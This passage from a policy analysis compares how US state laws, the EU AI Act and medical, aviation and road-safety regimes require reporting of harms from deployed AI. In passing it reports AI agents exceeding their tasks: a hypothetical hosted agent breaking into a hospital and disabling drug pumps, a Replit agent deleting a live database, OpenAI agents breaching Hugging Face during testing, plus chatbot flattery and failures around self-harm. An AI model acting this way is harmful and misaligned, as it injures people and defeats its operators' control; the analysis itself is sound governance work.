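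### A harm that all four laws would capture

The test is useful only if some harm could pass it. Suppose a customer asks an agent to check the security of the customer's website. The agent runs on a large frontier model on the developer's own servers. While unsupervised, it breaks into a hospital network and disables the drug pumps, seriously injuring 60 patients. The hospital calls the police, who trace the attack to the developer, and the developer finds the attack in its logs.

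All four laws would require a report. In California, it would go to the Office of Emergency Services, which already works on cybersecurity and could help other hospitals prepare. If the attack had injured only one patient, the EU duty would still apply as long as the injury was serious. The American duties might apply too, because their loss-of-control category has no minimum number of victims.

The table gives the first condition that clearly fails, or the one on which the result depends.

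| Harm | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager's death after long chatbot use | Definition: one death | Definition: one death | Definition: one death | Knowledge: depends on whether the developer links the death to its model |
| Alleged discrimination by Workday's tool | Actor: not known to be a frontier developer | Actor: same | Actor: same | Actor: not known to provide a covered model |
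| Similar hiring tool built on a frontier model | Definition: no catastrophe | Definition: same | Definition: same | Knowledge: developer doesn't see who is hired |
| Replit agent's deletion of a live database | Definition: no injury, small loss | Definition: same | Definition: same | Definition: data probably isn't "property" |
| Intrusion and fraud with an open-weight model | Model if small, definition if large | Model or definition | Model or definition | Model if small, otherwise usually knowledge |
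| Invented attack on a hospital by a hosted agent | Captured | Captured | Captured | Captured |

The state laws give the same result in every case, since New York adopted California's definition and Illinois's is very similar. Those definitions exclude most of the cases regardless of what the developer knows. More of the cases meet the EU definition, but whether the developer's duties apply to them then depends on information the developer may not have.

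### What incident databases can and can't show

A few chosen cases can't show how common each failure is. For that, researchers mostly rely on public databases of AI incidents, which volunteers and research groups compile largely from news stories. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used one of these, the AI Incident Database, to look for signs that monitoring and reporting rules work after deployment.

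They started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026 that they considered relevant, and removed scams, deliberate misuse and several other categories. That left 480 incidents. They then used software to search the reports for keywords and other evidence connected to nine provisions in the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary American risk framework. The word "recall", for example, could count as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system.

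In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Among the incidents to which they applied the Act's reporting rule, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) through internal monitoring. More encouragingly, 57.5% of incidents led to some kind of recall, suspension or removal, although this usually followed harm and outside pressure.

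These figures are much weaker evidence of lawbreaking than they look. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems did not apply when the incidents happened, so companies could not have broken them. The 77.1% figure also depends on what journalists wrote, and a news story may leave out a report that a company did make. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation is different from a failure to comply. They have not yet checked their automated coding against experts' judgments.

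Their most striking comparison is partly circular. They rated 87.5% of internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the rest. But they counted how a company detected an incident as evidence of compliance, so internally detected incidents were bound to score well. The 5.3% figure is also unreliable because a company that finds a fault and quietly fixes it usually generates no news story, so the database will contain few such faults.

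The study supports the conclusion that, excluding deliberate misuse, very few publicly known AI failures came to light because a company was monitoring its own system. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. This does not show that companies detect only 5% of all failures.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare press coverage with a fuller count, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the official count reached 22. The correlation between the two counts was only 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly.

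The researchers also used each source to label every month, for example as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, not much more than the 9.7% expected by chance. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the problem, because the database seems to have included some crashes outside California and some cars supervised by human drivers. Even so, press reports alone seem inadequate for telling whether self-driving cars were becoming more dangerous.

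The gap may be far larger for harms in private conversations. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. It found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, only six of which were individual cases. It estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place in the United States that year.

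The 4 million figure is a rough estimate of conversations, not injuries. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that people used other chatbots much as they used ChatGPT. They also applied OpenAI's failure rates to all conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI had measured those rates on deliberately difficult ones, so the estimate is probably too high. Even if it were 100 times too high, there would still be 40,000 conversations, compared with 12 database entries.

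They explain that news-based databases are more likely to capture sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow or widespread harms, and that more reports don't necessarily mean more danger per use. They estimate that conversations about self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while undesired responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of undesired responses would therefore have fallen from 60% to 33%.

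The best-known incidents of 2026 did not reach the public through mandatory reports either. GovAI says the public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that rogue agents had breached. Hugging Face, for instance, announced its breach before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. OpenAI did notify the EU of the breach, but the incident began in testing.

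Authorities also act without incident reports. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents and can lead to product changes. But no one had a duty to tell a regulator about Adam Raine's death, and his parents took about four months to bring the case to court. Someone with less evidence or less money might never have sued.

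### A thousand invented harms

No one knows what share of deployment harms meets each condition, so the numbers in this calculation are invented. They illustrate how the conditions combine and are not an estimate of how many harms the laws capture.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 deployment harms, 60% involve a model made by a covered developer, and half of those involve a covered model. Of the harms involving covered models, 2% qualify under present definitions and 50% under wider ones. In both cases, the developer learns of 20% of the qualifying harms and connects them to its model, and 80% of its reports reach someone who can act.

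| Condition | Assumed share | Left under present definitions | Left under wider definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered actor | 60% | 600 | 600 |
| Covered model | 50% | 300 | 300 |
| Qualifying event | 2% or 50% | 6 | 150 |
| Developer learns of it | 20% | 1.2 | 30 |
| Report reaches someone who can act | 80% | about 1 | 24 |

Under present definitions, the laws capture about one harm in 1,000. The definition excludes the largest share, 98% of the harms left when it is applied. The first condition excludes more harms, 400, but only because it is applied first, so the percentages better show which condition matters most.

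With the wider definitions, the laws capture 24 harms instead of one, but they still miss 976. The developer never learns of 120 of the 150 harms that now qualify. Even if every harm involving a covered model qualified, the laws would capture only 48. Under the wider definitions, they would capture 72 if the developer learned of 60% of the qualifying harms.

Assuming that a developer learns of a fixed 20% of harms overstates how many the wider definitions would capture, because a developer is much more likely to hear about a catastrophe than about an unfair rejection letter. Suppose it learns of 90% of the harms that already qualify but only 10% of those that the wider definitions add. The number captured then rises from about 4 to about 16, roughly a fourfold increase instead of a 24-fold one. The developer would miss 130 of the 150 qualifying harms, mostly the smaller ones that lawmakers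 had widened the definitions to include.

Other assumptions would change the totals. Wider definitions would solve much of the problem if developers heard about nearly every harm, but cases such as the hiring tool give little reason to expect that.

### Should laws about catastrophe have to capture lesser harms?

A defender of SB 53 could fairly object that this test uses the wrong standard. The state laws concern catastrophic risk, and a law should be judged by the harms it was written to address. On this view, the death of Adam Raine and the Replit deletion don't show whether SB 53 works.

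For those two harms and the hiring case, the objection is largely right. California's legislators did not set out to make developers report a single suicide, an unfair rejection or a deleted database. SB 53's finding about monitoring AI after deployment imposes no duty, and reading it as a promise to collect every everyday harm would be a stretch. Someone still needs to deal with these harms, but their absence from SB 53 reports does not mean the law failed to do what it was meant to do.

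Some omissions do count as failures at that task. The clearest is the attack on Hugging Face, which California officials said OpenAI didn't have to report. A law meant to help prevent catastrophes should probably collect warnings before many people are hurt. The open-weight case could also be a failure if a model below the compute threshold helped cause a catastrophe.

The objection is less convincing for the EU. Its definition of a serious incident expressly includes a single death and breaches of fundamental rights, and it applies to model providers even though lawmakers wrote it for AI systems. If a death like Adam Raine's happened in Dublin and the developer didn't report it because it never connected the death to its model, the EU duty would have missed a harm it was meant to cover. Missing the hiring case would matter less if the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems covered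 it, but the EU has postponed those rules.

Legislators can correct many of the failures on catastrophic risk by changing what developers must report and which models the rules cover. These changes would help much less in the hiring case, because the employer would still hold the records of the decisions that reveal the discrimination.

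## What the law already asks of deployers

Deployers, such as an employer that uses a biased hiring tool, have many legal duties not to cause harm but far fewer duties to report it. Supporters of developer-focused laws are partly right if they reply that other law already deals with deployers. Germany and Colorado, for example, both prohibit age discrimination in hiring, whether or not the employer uses AI. An employer that breaks this prohibition may have to compensate a rejected applicant who sues and wins, but it doesn't have to tell anyone about the other people it rejected unfairly. A duty to report requires someone who knows of a harm to tell an authority, even if no victim has complained.

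### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general reporting duty for deployers, but only for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as screening job applications or credit scoring, and Annex III lists these purposes. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and toys, which Annex I covers.

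The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use. If using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to Blue Note Logic, a website that lists the act's obligations.

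Article 72 also requires the system's provider, normally the product company, to actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers. The provider must write a plan for doing this.

Article 73 then requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. It must report as soon as it finds a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. If the deployer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead.

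The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that a deployer can also become a provider. Under Article 25, this happens if a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

### One incident at a German employer

Suppose a Dutch product company builds a hiring tool on a Californian developer's model and first sells it in January 2028, when the rules for Annex III systems will apply. An employer in Stuttgart buys it. By April the tool has led the employer to interview 30% of younger applicants and 24% of equally qualified older ones, the same gap as in the earlier hiring example.

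The employer holds the applicants' ages and the tool's decisions, so it could quickly calculate the gap. Whether it has to is less clear, because Article 26 ties monitoring to the instructions for use. If the instructions cover error messages and staff training but not comparing age groups, an employer could follow them and never find the gap. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act to let deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect bias. The new provision expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

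Applicants can't fill this gap. The employer must tell them that it uses the tool, and anyone can complain to the authority about a breach of the act, but a rejected applicant can't see the pass rates.

Suppose the works council, which represents the employees, asks for the figures, and the personnel department sees the gap on 3 April. An employer can sometimes justify unequal pass rates under discrimination law, so its lawyers must decide whether this is a serious incident. If they conclude on 24 April that it is, the employer must immediately tell the Dutch company and then the German authority. The Dutch company's 15 days would run until 9 May.

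On a stricter reading, the employer became aware of the incident when it saw the figures. The Article 73 deadline runs from the day that the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware. The Dutch company's deadline would then have been 18 April, six days before it heard anything. Lawmakers probably didn't intend that result, but the wording allows it.

The German authority must pass a report about fundamental rights to the national bodies that protect those rights, and must notify the European Commission of every serious incident. The AI Office, the EU's frontier-AI authority, is part of the Commission, so a report about a Stuttgart employer could reach it, although Article 73 doesn't require the report to identify the underlying model.

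The Californian developer might never hear about an incident, because Articles 26, 72 and 73 don't require anyone to tell the company that trained the model. Article 25 does require a written agreement between the Dutch company and the suppliers of its components, and the Omnibus added fines for failing to comply. But the agreement is meant to give the Dutch company the information and technical help it needs to meet its own duties, and doesn't have to cover reporting incidents back to suppliers. If the Dutch company suspected the model, it would probably contact the developer to get it fixed, but it might instead adjust its own instructions without telling the developer.

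Incident reports take a different route if the model's developer also sells the hiring tool. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the model, and that provider reports serious incidents to the Office. The Office must then forward the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. For an American developer with a representative in Dublin, that would be the Irish authority, so the German authority might have to rely on the employer's notice.

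The law may be hardest to enforce when an employer doesn't buy a hiring tool but its staff paste CVs into a general assistant and ask for a ranking. AI Act Register Pilot, a small compliance-software vendor, gives a similar example, in which a company connects a general-purpose model to its CV screening and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. As a provider, the employer would have to write the monitoring plan and report serious incidents itself. A company that uses AI this casually is unlikely to know that it has these duties.

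### Draft guidance and postponed duties

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). DLA Piper (2025) says the draft is meant to clarify vague terms in the definition of a serious incident, separate the duties of providers and deployers, and show how these reports fit with those under other EU laws. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* adds that the draft describes reporting as both an early warning for authorities and a way to hold providers accountable. The guidance would help the Stuttgart lawyers, who have to decide when unequal treatment becomes reportable and which company files the report.

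Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission still had not published it in September 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In November 2025 the Commission had already published a template for incidents involving models with systemic risk, so their developers had a finished form well before the makers of hiring tools did.

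The Omnibus then postponed many of the duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

| Rule | Who it binds | Start date in the amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 25 and 26, for Annex III systems such as hiring tools | Deployers and others in the supply chain | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 25 and 26, for Annex I systems such as safety components in lifts | The same | 2 August 2028 |
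| Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |

The last row is misleading. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. But these articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, Article 73 probably binds nobody in practice.

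Another clause makes this more likely and extends the delay for some products. The act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the postponed date only if its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus's recitals, the date of the first sale counts for every later copy of the same type and model. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be sold to new employers in 2030 without any of these duties, as long as its design hasn't changed significantly. Few AI products stay the same for that long, and replacing the underlying model would seem to be a significant change, though the Omnibus doesn't settle the point. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

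Lawmakers had practical reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that the act requires, according to Forkast, a trade publication. A report is of little use without an authority to receive it. But Article 26 also requires the employer to tell the provider, and the EU could have kept that duty on schedule because it needs neither a new authority nor a technical standard.

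### An assistant outside both EU regimes

The bank's agent in Dublin would remain outside these rules even after 2028. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but answering questions and moving money are not on the list. Articles 26, 72 and 73 therefore wouldn't apply to the bank or the product company. If the developer's model posed systemic risk, Article 55 would require the developer to report incidents, but only those it learned about.

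Neither regime covers the case of the customer who keeps taking out overdrafts. The AI Act doesn't require the bank or the product company to tell the developer, the AI Office or an Irish authority what it knows about him. The act does require the product company to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. It also requires both companies to support AI literacy among their staff, although under the Omnibus they now needn't guarantee any particular level.

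This gap remains however severe the harm, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. If a start-up builds a companion app on someone else's model and a user dies, the start-up has no duty under Article 73 unless the app is high-risk for some other reason. The developer may have to report the death, but the start-up has the conversations and is more likely to hear from the family.

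Other EU law covers some of these events. Data protection law generally gives the bank 72 hours to report a personal data breach that puts people at risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report major technology incidents to their supervisors, so the bank might have to report the weekend of doubled payments to the Central Bank of Ireland. Neither law would require the bank to report that the agent gave someone bad advice about debt.

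### Colorado's shorter statute

American law has no general equivalent of Article 26. The table covers the laws that defenders of American law might cite instead. None of them requires anyone to send the information to the model's developer or to the state offices that receive frontier incident reports.

| Law | Must anyone report a harm? | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Apparently not to an authority | People affected by a decision receive notices |
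| California SB 243 | Only yearly totals and descriptions of safeguards | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| California's Adam's Law | In some cases involving a child's self-harm or death | Parents |
| New York's AI companion law | No | None |
| California's data-breach law | Yes, if someone obtains personal data | Customers, and the Attorney General for larger breaches |
| Consumer protection and civil liability | No general duty | Agencies and courts can demand records |

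Colorado nearly went much further. Its 2024 AI act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and to tell the state's Attorney General within 90 days of discovering any. Developers would also have had to warn the Attorney General and known deployers about discrimination risks they discovered.

Colorado's original act will not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new act starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of the Grok models, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

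Colorado's replacement law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Proskauer, an employment law firm, lists hiring, promotion, pay and performance management among the decisions employers should check. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. The new law also seems to drop the report to the Attorney General.

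If the Stuttgart employer had an office in Denver, an applicant there could learn that the tool had influenced her rejection and might get a person to review it. That could correct one bad decision, but it wouldn't reveal the gap between age groups, because the reviewer would be looking at one application. The employer's records could reveal the gap, but mainly to an investigator who already had a reason to ask for them. Ordinary discrimination law still makes the employer liable, but Colorado's rules give the state no obvious way to learn that an employer's tool has discriminated.

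### Companion chatbots

States have been more willing to regulate products that simulate a relationship. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to the "operators" of companion chatbots. Levi, McTigue and Slawe (2025), in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, list three main duties: telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, maintaining safety protocols, and reporting every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports begin in July 2027, according to TechInformed.

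Those reports include the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services and a description of its protocols. They don't include deaths or injuries. An operator could refer 10,000 people in a year because its users are in great distress or because its filter is sensitive, and the office couldn't tell which from the total. The figures would still be useful if the office could compare operators that measure referrals the same way. Injured users can also sue for at least $1,000 per violation, as Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* explains.

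Newsom signed a much more detailed law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Legislators called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law replaces SB 243's rules for users the operator knows are minors. Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

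Many of these duties are duties not to cause harm. Under Adam's Law, before offering children a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator must assess the risks and document how it will reduce them. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child, or using excessive flattery. Excessive flattery comes close to the fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, so a regulator could act on that fault under Adam's Law, at least where the users are children.

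The law also moves information about harm, mostly between the operator and the public:

- If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a parent where practicable.
- If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with chatbot conversations, it must preserve the relevant records for at least three years.
- Anyone must be able to report a child safety incident to the operator.
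- The Attorney General must open a separate public complaint channel by 1 January 2028.

The rule on records is an improvement, because a family or an investigator could still find the conversations long after they would normally have been deleted. But the operator doesn't have to tell the state about the death. The California State Senate's announcement, *A Victory for Children*, refers to an incident reporting mechanism "overseen by the Attorney General", which sounds more like mandatory reporting than it is. The operator must accept reports from others, and the Attorney General learns of an individual case if someone complains or if an investigation or audit uncovers it.

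Independent audits may fill part of the gap. Operators must have a first audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and another every two years. They must send a summary to the Attorney General, who can demand the full report for cause, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). The full report remains confidential. National Law Review notes that operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That could leave out many companion apps from young companies, even though a small company's popular app can harm a lonely teenager as much as a large company's.

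If Adam's Law had been fully in force in April 2025, OpenAI would probably have counted as the operator of ChatGPT as well as the developer of its model. It might have had to warn Adam Raine's parents before his death, depending on whether it had identified a credible and imminent threat. Afterwards it would have had to keep his conversations, but it wouldn't have had to report to the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services. If a start-up had run the chatbot on OpenAI's model, the start-up would have had these duties, and OpenAI might never have heard about the case.

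The law's definition also excludes customer-service chatbots, so it wouldn't help the bank customer, even if he were 17.

Since November 2025, New York's law on AI companions has required operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. As enacted, the law doesn't require operators to report a death or injury to the state.

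A Virginia bill, SB 796, comes much closer to a deployment-harm report. It would require companies with chatbots to report certain incidents to the state's Attorney General within 15 days of learning about them, with whatever details they know by then. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to contact emergency services or the police if a user faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. PolicyRisk's *VA SB796 2027* lists the bill as passed, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has become law. The 15-day deadline matches SB 53's, but the duty to report begins with an incident connected to a chatbot and doesn't require a catastrophe.

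### Breach notices, consumer protection and lawsuits

Data-breach law shows that a duty to report can apply to ordinary companies of every size. In California, a business must tell customers when an unauthorised person obtains certain unencrypted personal data. SB 446, signed in 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), set a 30-day deadline. The business must also send the Attorney General a copy of the notice if the breach affects more than 500 Californians. A company that holds the data on another company's behalf must tell the owner immediately. If a thief stole customers' records from the product company's servers, the company would therefore have to tell the bank.

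That last rule requires a company that discovers stolen data to tell the company accountable for it. The frontier laws have no equivalent requirement for deployment harms. But the rule applies only when someone has obtained data, so it doesn't cover an agent that gives one customer ruinous advice or fails to tell another about hardship relief.

Under a rule that US federal banking regulators adopted in 2021, a bank must also notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred, and its service providers must tell it about serious disruptions. The weekend of doubled payments might qualify if it materially disrupted banking for many customers. This is probably the best example for the view that existing law covers deployers, because the report would reach people who understand banks and can order one to repay its customers. But they might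 have no reason to ask which model the agent used or whether hospitals and schools were relying on the same one.

Consumer protection law covers more kinds of harm but relies on officials to ask companies for information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices and can order companies to answer questions. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into several AI companies over the risks to children who use chatbots as companions. Fortune (2025) reported that in the same month California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told OpenAI he had "serious concerns" about its chatbot's effects on children and teenagers. An official inquiry can uncover far more than a short incident form would. But officials have to know which companies to approach, and by the time they do, there have usually been complaints, news stories or deaths.

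Civil liability has the widest reach because courts can hear claims against companies that no AI statute covers. Fortune reported that the mother of a teenage boy in Florida had brought a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company. In the Workday case, the judge accepted that a software vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools. A defendant that blames the model may also bring its developer into the case, and the developer would then at least learn that something had gone wrong.

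The threat of damages gives the bank a good reason to prevent harm, but by itself it also discourages the bank from investigating and reporting harm that has already happened. Suppose the bank suspects that 5,000 customers each paid $200 too much because the agent didn't mention hardship relief. If it calculates and records the losses, it creates evidence for a claim of $1 million. If it does nothing, the customers will probably never find out, since each of them knows only about their own fees. A conscientious bank would investigate anyway, and its regulator might require it to.

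## How medicine, aviation and road safety divide the duty to report

A bank that suspects its AI agent is costing customers money has facts a regulator needs, but also has a good reason not to write them down. Hospitals, airlines and taxi fleets face the same conflict when equipment they bought from another company hurts someone. American regulators have spent decades trying to get them to report, with mixed results.

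### What a hospital must tell a device maker

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, takes reports from nearly everyone between the factory and the patient. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out their reporting duties. Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics ("user facilities" in the regulation) are in much the same position as AI deployers.

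| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection or FDA has asked |
| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | A malfunction of that kind | The manufacturer | 30 days |
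| Hospital or other user facility | A death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or other user facility | A serious injury | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Doctor or patient | Any problem they choose to report | FDA | None |

A hospital must report once it has information that reasonably suggests a device, or a mistake by staff in using it, may have been a factor in a death or serious injury. If a nurse misreads the display on a drug pump and the patient dies of an overdose, the hospital must report the death even if the pump worked perfectly. Such a report is useful because others may misread the same display. The report is not an admission that the pump or the hospital caused the death, and the hospital can later deny that either did. If a doctor or other qualified person reasonably concludes that the device played no part,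 the hospital need not report, but it must keep the reasoning on file for FDA inspectors.

These rules also address some of the questions that SB 53 leaves open about when a company "discovers" an incident. A hospital counts as aware of an event when any of its medical staff are, and it must have written procedures for identifying such events. An importer must act on information from any source, including unpublished scientific literature, according to eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* A manufacturer's five-day deadline can start when a responsible manager learns from a trend analysis that the public needs protection. None of the AI laws is as clear about a developer that knows of a harm only as a statistic.

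Much of the information passes through the manufacturer, whose own report to FDA must include what the hospital told it. Both the company that can fix the device and the agency that can order changes therefore hear about a serious injury. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in FDA's central database under mandatory requirements. Manufacturers often file what a hospital or doctor has told them, so this figure doesn't measure the share of problems they notice themselves.

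The duty exempts doctors' offices, a category that includes dentists and school clinics. Hospitals also don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so if a nurse catches a faulty pump in time, the FDA may hear of it only if someone chooses to tell the agency or the manufacturer.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

American law mostly lets doctors and patients decide whether to report a bad reaction to a medicine. Drug makers must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning of it, but they usually depend on a doctor or patient to notice the reaction and report it.

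Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. In a systematic review published in 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared voluntary reports with the reactions researchers found by looking more closely, for example in patients' records. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%. For serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%.

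Doctors' reports can be enough to reveal a rare and distinctive reaction to a widely used drug. They are a poor guide to how common the reaction is, because a rise in reports may only mean that doctors have read about it in the news. Making reports compulsory doesn't guarantee that people file them. Bommasani and colleagues note evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

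One remedy is to look for harms instead of waiting for reports. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators that began in 1998. RADAR investigated individual cases and found reactions to cancer therapies and blood thinners that clinical trials and ordinary reports had missed. Such investigations require skilled people and access to patients' records, so they cost much more per case than a reporting form.

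Reporting works far better for some events. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, with more than ten reporting systems contributing. A pilot who hits a goose will almost certainly notice and is unlikely to be blamed, whereas a doctor whose patient develops a rash may not connect it with the drug, or may worry about having prescribed it.

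### A pilot's report to NASA

Aviation also requires both makers and operators to report. An aircraft manufacturer must report certain defects to the FAA, and after a crash, an airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The board can't punish anyone, but it lets outside parties take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim suggest that companies cooperate partly to get access to the information.

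The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) covers the much larger number of events in which nobody gets hurt. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it voluntary, confidential reports. NASA runs the system for the FAA and has no power over anyone's licence.

A pilot who misreads a chart and descends below her assigned altitude can report it to NASA, which removes her name before adding the report to its database and sends her proof that she filed it. If the FAA hears about the descent from air traffic control, it can still find that she broke the rules. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she reported within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. Gailmard and colleagues list it as immunity from FAA enforcement, which makes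 it sound broader than it is.

The FAA gives up punishing some honest mistakes, and in exchange it learns about problems such as a confusing chart before they cause a crash. Near misses are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. ASRS has received more than two million reports since the 1970s, some with information that the FAA couldn't get elsewhere.

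Copying the system has proved difficult. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because they compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information. The AI industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. Wei and Heim also warn that a regulator that works this closely with an industry may come to serve the industry's interests.

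Pilots have a personal reason to report to NASA's ASRS, because a report can save their licence. A bank clerk who spots a fraudulent password reset has no licence to protect, so the same offer would give him little reason to report it, though he might still do so if his employer encouraged him.

### Crashes and the data that cars send back

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on automated driving in June 2021. The order required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the technology was running within 30 seconds of the impact, whether or not it was at fault. The deadline for reporting the most serious crashes was originally one day, and NHTSA extended it to five days in 2025.

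A company's deadline started when it had "notice" of a crash, which could come from any source, including a news story or a customer's claim, so the company couldn't wait for its own engineers to confirm what happened. The order also avoided arguments over definitions, because a death or an inflated airbag is easy to recognise. NHTSA had seen vaguer wording cause problems. When it was unclear which documents about safety defects car makers had to hand over, some denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. One maker later recalled vehicles for the faults NHTSA had identified.

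Even with clear rules, what companies could report depended on telemetry, the data a vehicle sends back to its maker or operator. A robotaxi company usually owns the car, monitors it constantly and knows about a crash within seconds. The maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may not learn of a crash until the owner complains, unless the car transmits data automatically.

Uneven access to crash data skewed the figures. From July 2021 to mid-May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273 of them involved Teslas. That total doesn't show that Teslas crashed more often per mile, because Tesla had many cars with such systems on the road and those cars sent back data. NHTSA warned that makers with better access to crash data might report more crashes.

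Counts of AI incidents would have the same bias, so before comparing developers' totals, regulators would need to know how closely each developer had looked for incidents.

### Power morcellators

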